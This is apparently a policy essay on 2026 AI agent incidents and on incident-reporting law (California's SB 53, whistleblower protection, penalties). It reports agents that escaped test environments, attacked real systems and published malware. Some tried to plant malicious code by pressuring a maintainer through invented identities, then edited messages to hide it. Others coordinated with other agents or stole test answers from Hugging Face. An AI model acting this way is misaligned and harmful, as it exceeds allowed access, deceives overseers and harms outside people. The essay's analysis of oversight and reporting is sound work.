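The UK AI Security Institute's test in July was one of them. The institute gave AI agents a difficult hacking challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

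In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no real-world harm.

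The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides the source of its traffic, and they stopped every run within about an hour. AISI told the affected people and the company that hosts the project before it published the report.

Much of the report is about AISI's own mistakes. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider that decision soon enough as models improved. Some instructions wrongly implied that an agent could succeed only by going beyond the task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. In October AISI followed up by investigating why Mythos 5 had misbehaved.

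Outside experts mostly approved of the decision to publish. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's cybersecurity agency, on what the recent incidents had in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an organisation that tests AI models, defended the experiment as reasonable but agreed with Martin about monitoring.

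Anthropic's reports show that an organisation can miss serious incidents at first. In July the company searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic (2026) also withdrew its first explanation of the incidents. It had described them as closer to operational failures, because a partner had accidentally connected the tests to the internet and the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In the most serious case, fifteen outside systems installed malicious software that the model had published. When researchers replayed that case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on. An accident report that nobody updates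 can therefore mislead readers badly. Anthropic has hired METR to investigate independently, with access to staff who may share confidential information.

The largest incident was at OpenAI, whose agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's own technical report says the behaviour had first appeared in the company's research more than two months earlier. The stuck valve of 1977 was an uncomfortably similar warning, but this time the warning and the accident happened inside the same company.

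### What AI companies have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident:

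- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

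Under the first item, a company needn't report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. By then the thieves may have copied the weights many times.

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the attack by 700 AI agents on the company Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's first law on AI accidents. LawAI, a legal research group, agrees that the law's first three categories of reportable accident don't apply and doubts that the fourth does. Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

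An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators narrowed some categories in the draft law to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They reasonably wanted to avoid burdening companies with reports of trivial events. But the most valuable report that the nuclear industry failed to share, about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, concerned an event that hurt nobody.

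Defenders of the law can say that it was only meant as a start. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later rules, and accept that California will have to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. A rule covering near misses would help most with that. It could require a report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. Under the current law, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, but after Anthropic's correction this should be a duty.

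New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York requires reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Protection for people who speak up

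AI companies may not notice their own accidents, or may choose not to report them, so governments also need to hear from employees, who can risk a lot of money by speaking up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that existing law would have given him little protection. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and most of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal.

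They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, soon after she objected to a planned product. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk objecting.

SB 53 lets an employee with reasonable grounds report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if the company has broken no law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

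But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Any other engineer who sees something alarming has to rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes. The protected employees can go to their managers, the attorney general or a federal authority. The new protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist, even though publicity saved Kokotajlo's shares.

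Congress has considered federal protection for AI whistleblowers but has not passed it. A good law would cover everyone who works on a model, including contractors, and let them report to a named office with technical staff. A similar office for gene editing would have given Porteus and Mello somewhere to report what they knew in 2018.

### Who can punish a private AI company

He Jiankui is a useful test because almost everyone who could punish a scientist punished him.

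| Who | What they did to He | Hold over a private AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Barred him for life from state research money | Weak: investors mostly want faster progress, though a government can cancel its contracts |
| Licensing body | Barred him for life from assisted reproduction | None in the US, where developers need no licence |
| Journal | Didn't publish his results; one retracted his ethical principles | Almost none: a company can publish on its own website, or not at all |
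| Court | Sent him to prison and fined him | Strong, but only where the law sets a duty |
| Employer | Dismissed him | The company can dismiss its staff, including those who complain, but won't punish itself |

Academic scientists depend on all five, but a private AI company depends mainly on one. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can face this penalty, which has revenue of just over $500 million. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

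Ordinary law offers limited protection against break-ins by AI agents. American hacking law targets people who knowingly break into computers, and it is doubtful whether that covers a company whose agents did so unexpectedly. Victims can sue for negligence, but they first have to find out who attacked them.

Legislators could fairly easily let courts set fines as a share of revenue, which would matter to a large company. A much lower fine for companies that promptly report their own accidents would reduce the temptation to stay quiet. Legislators could also create a licence that a regulator can suspend, as the bills now before Congress partly would. Suspension would hurt an AI company more than most fines, because its rivals would keep working while it waited.
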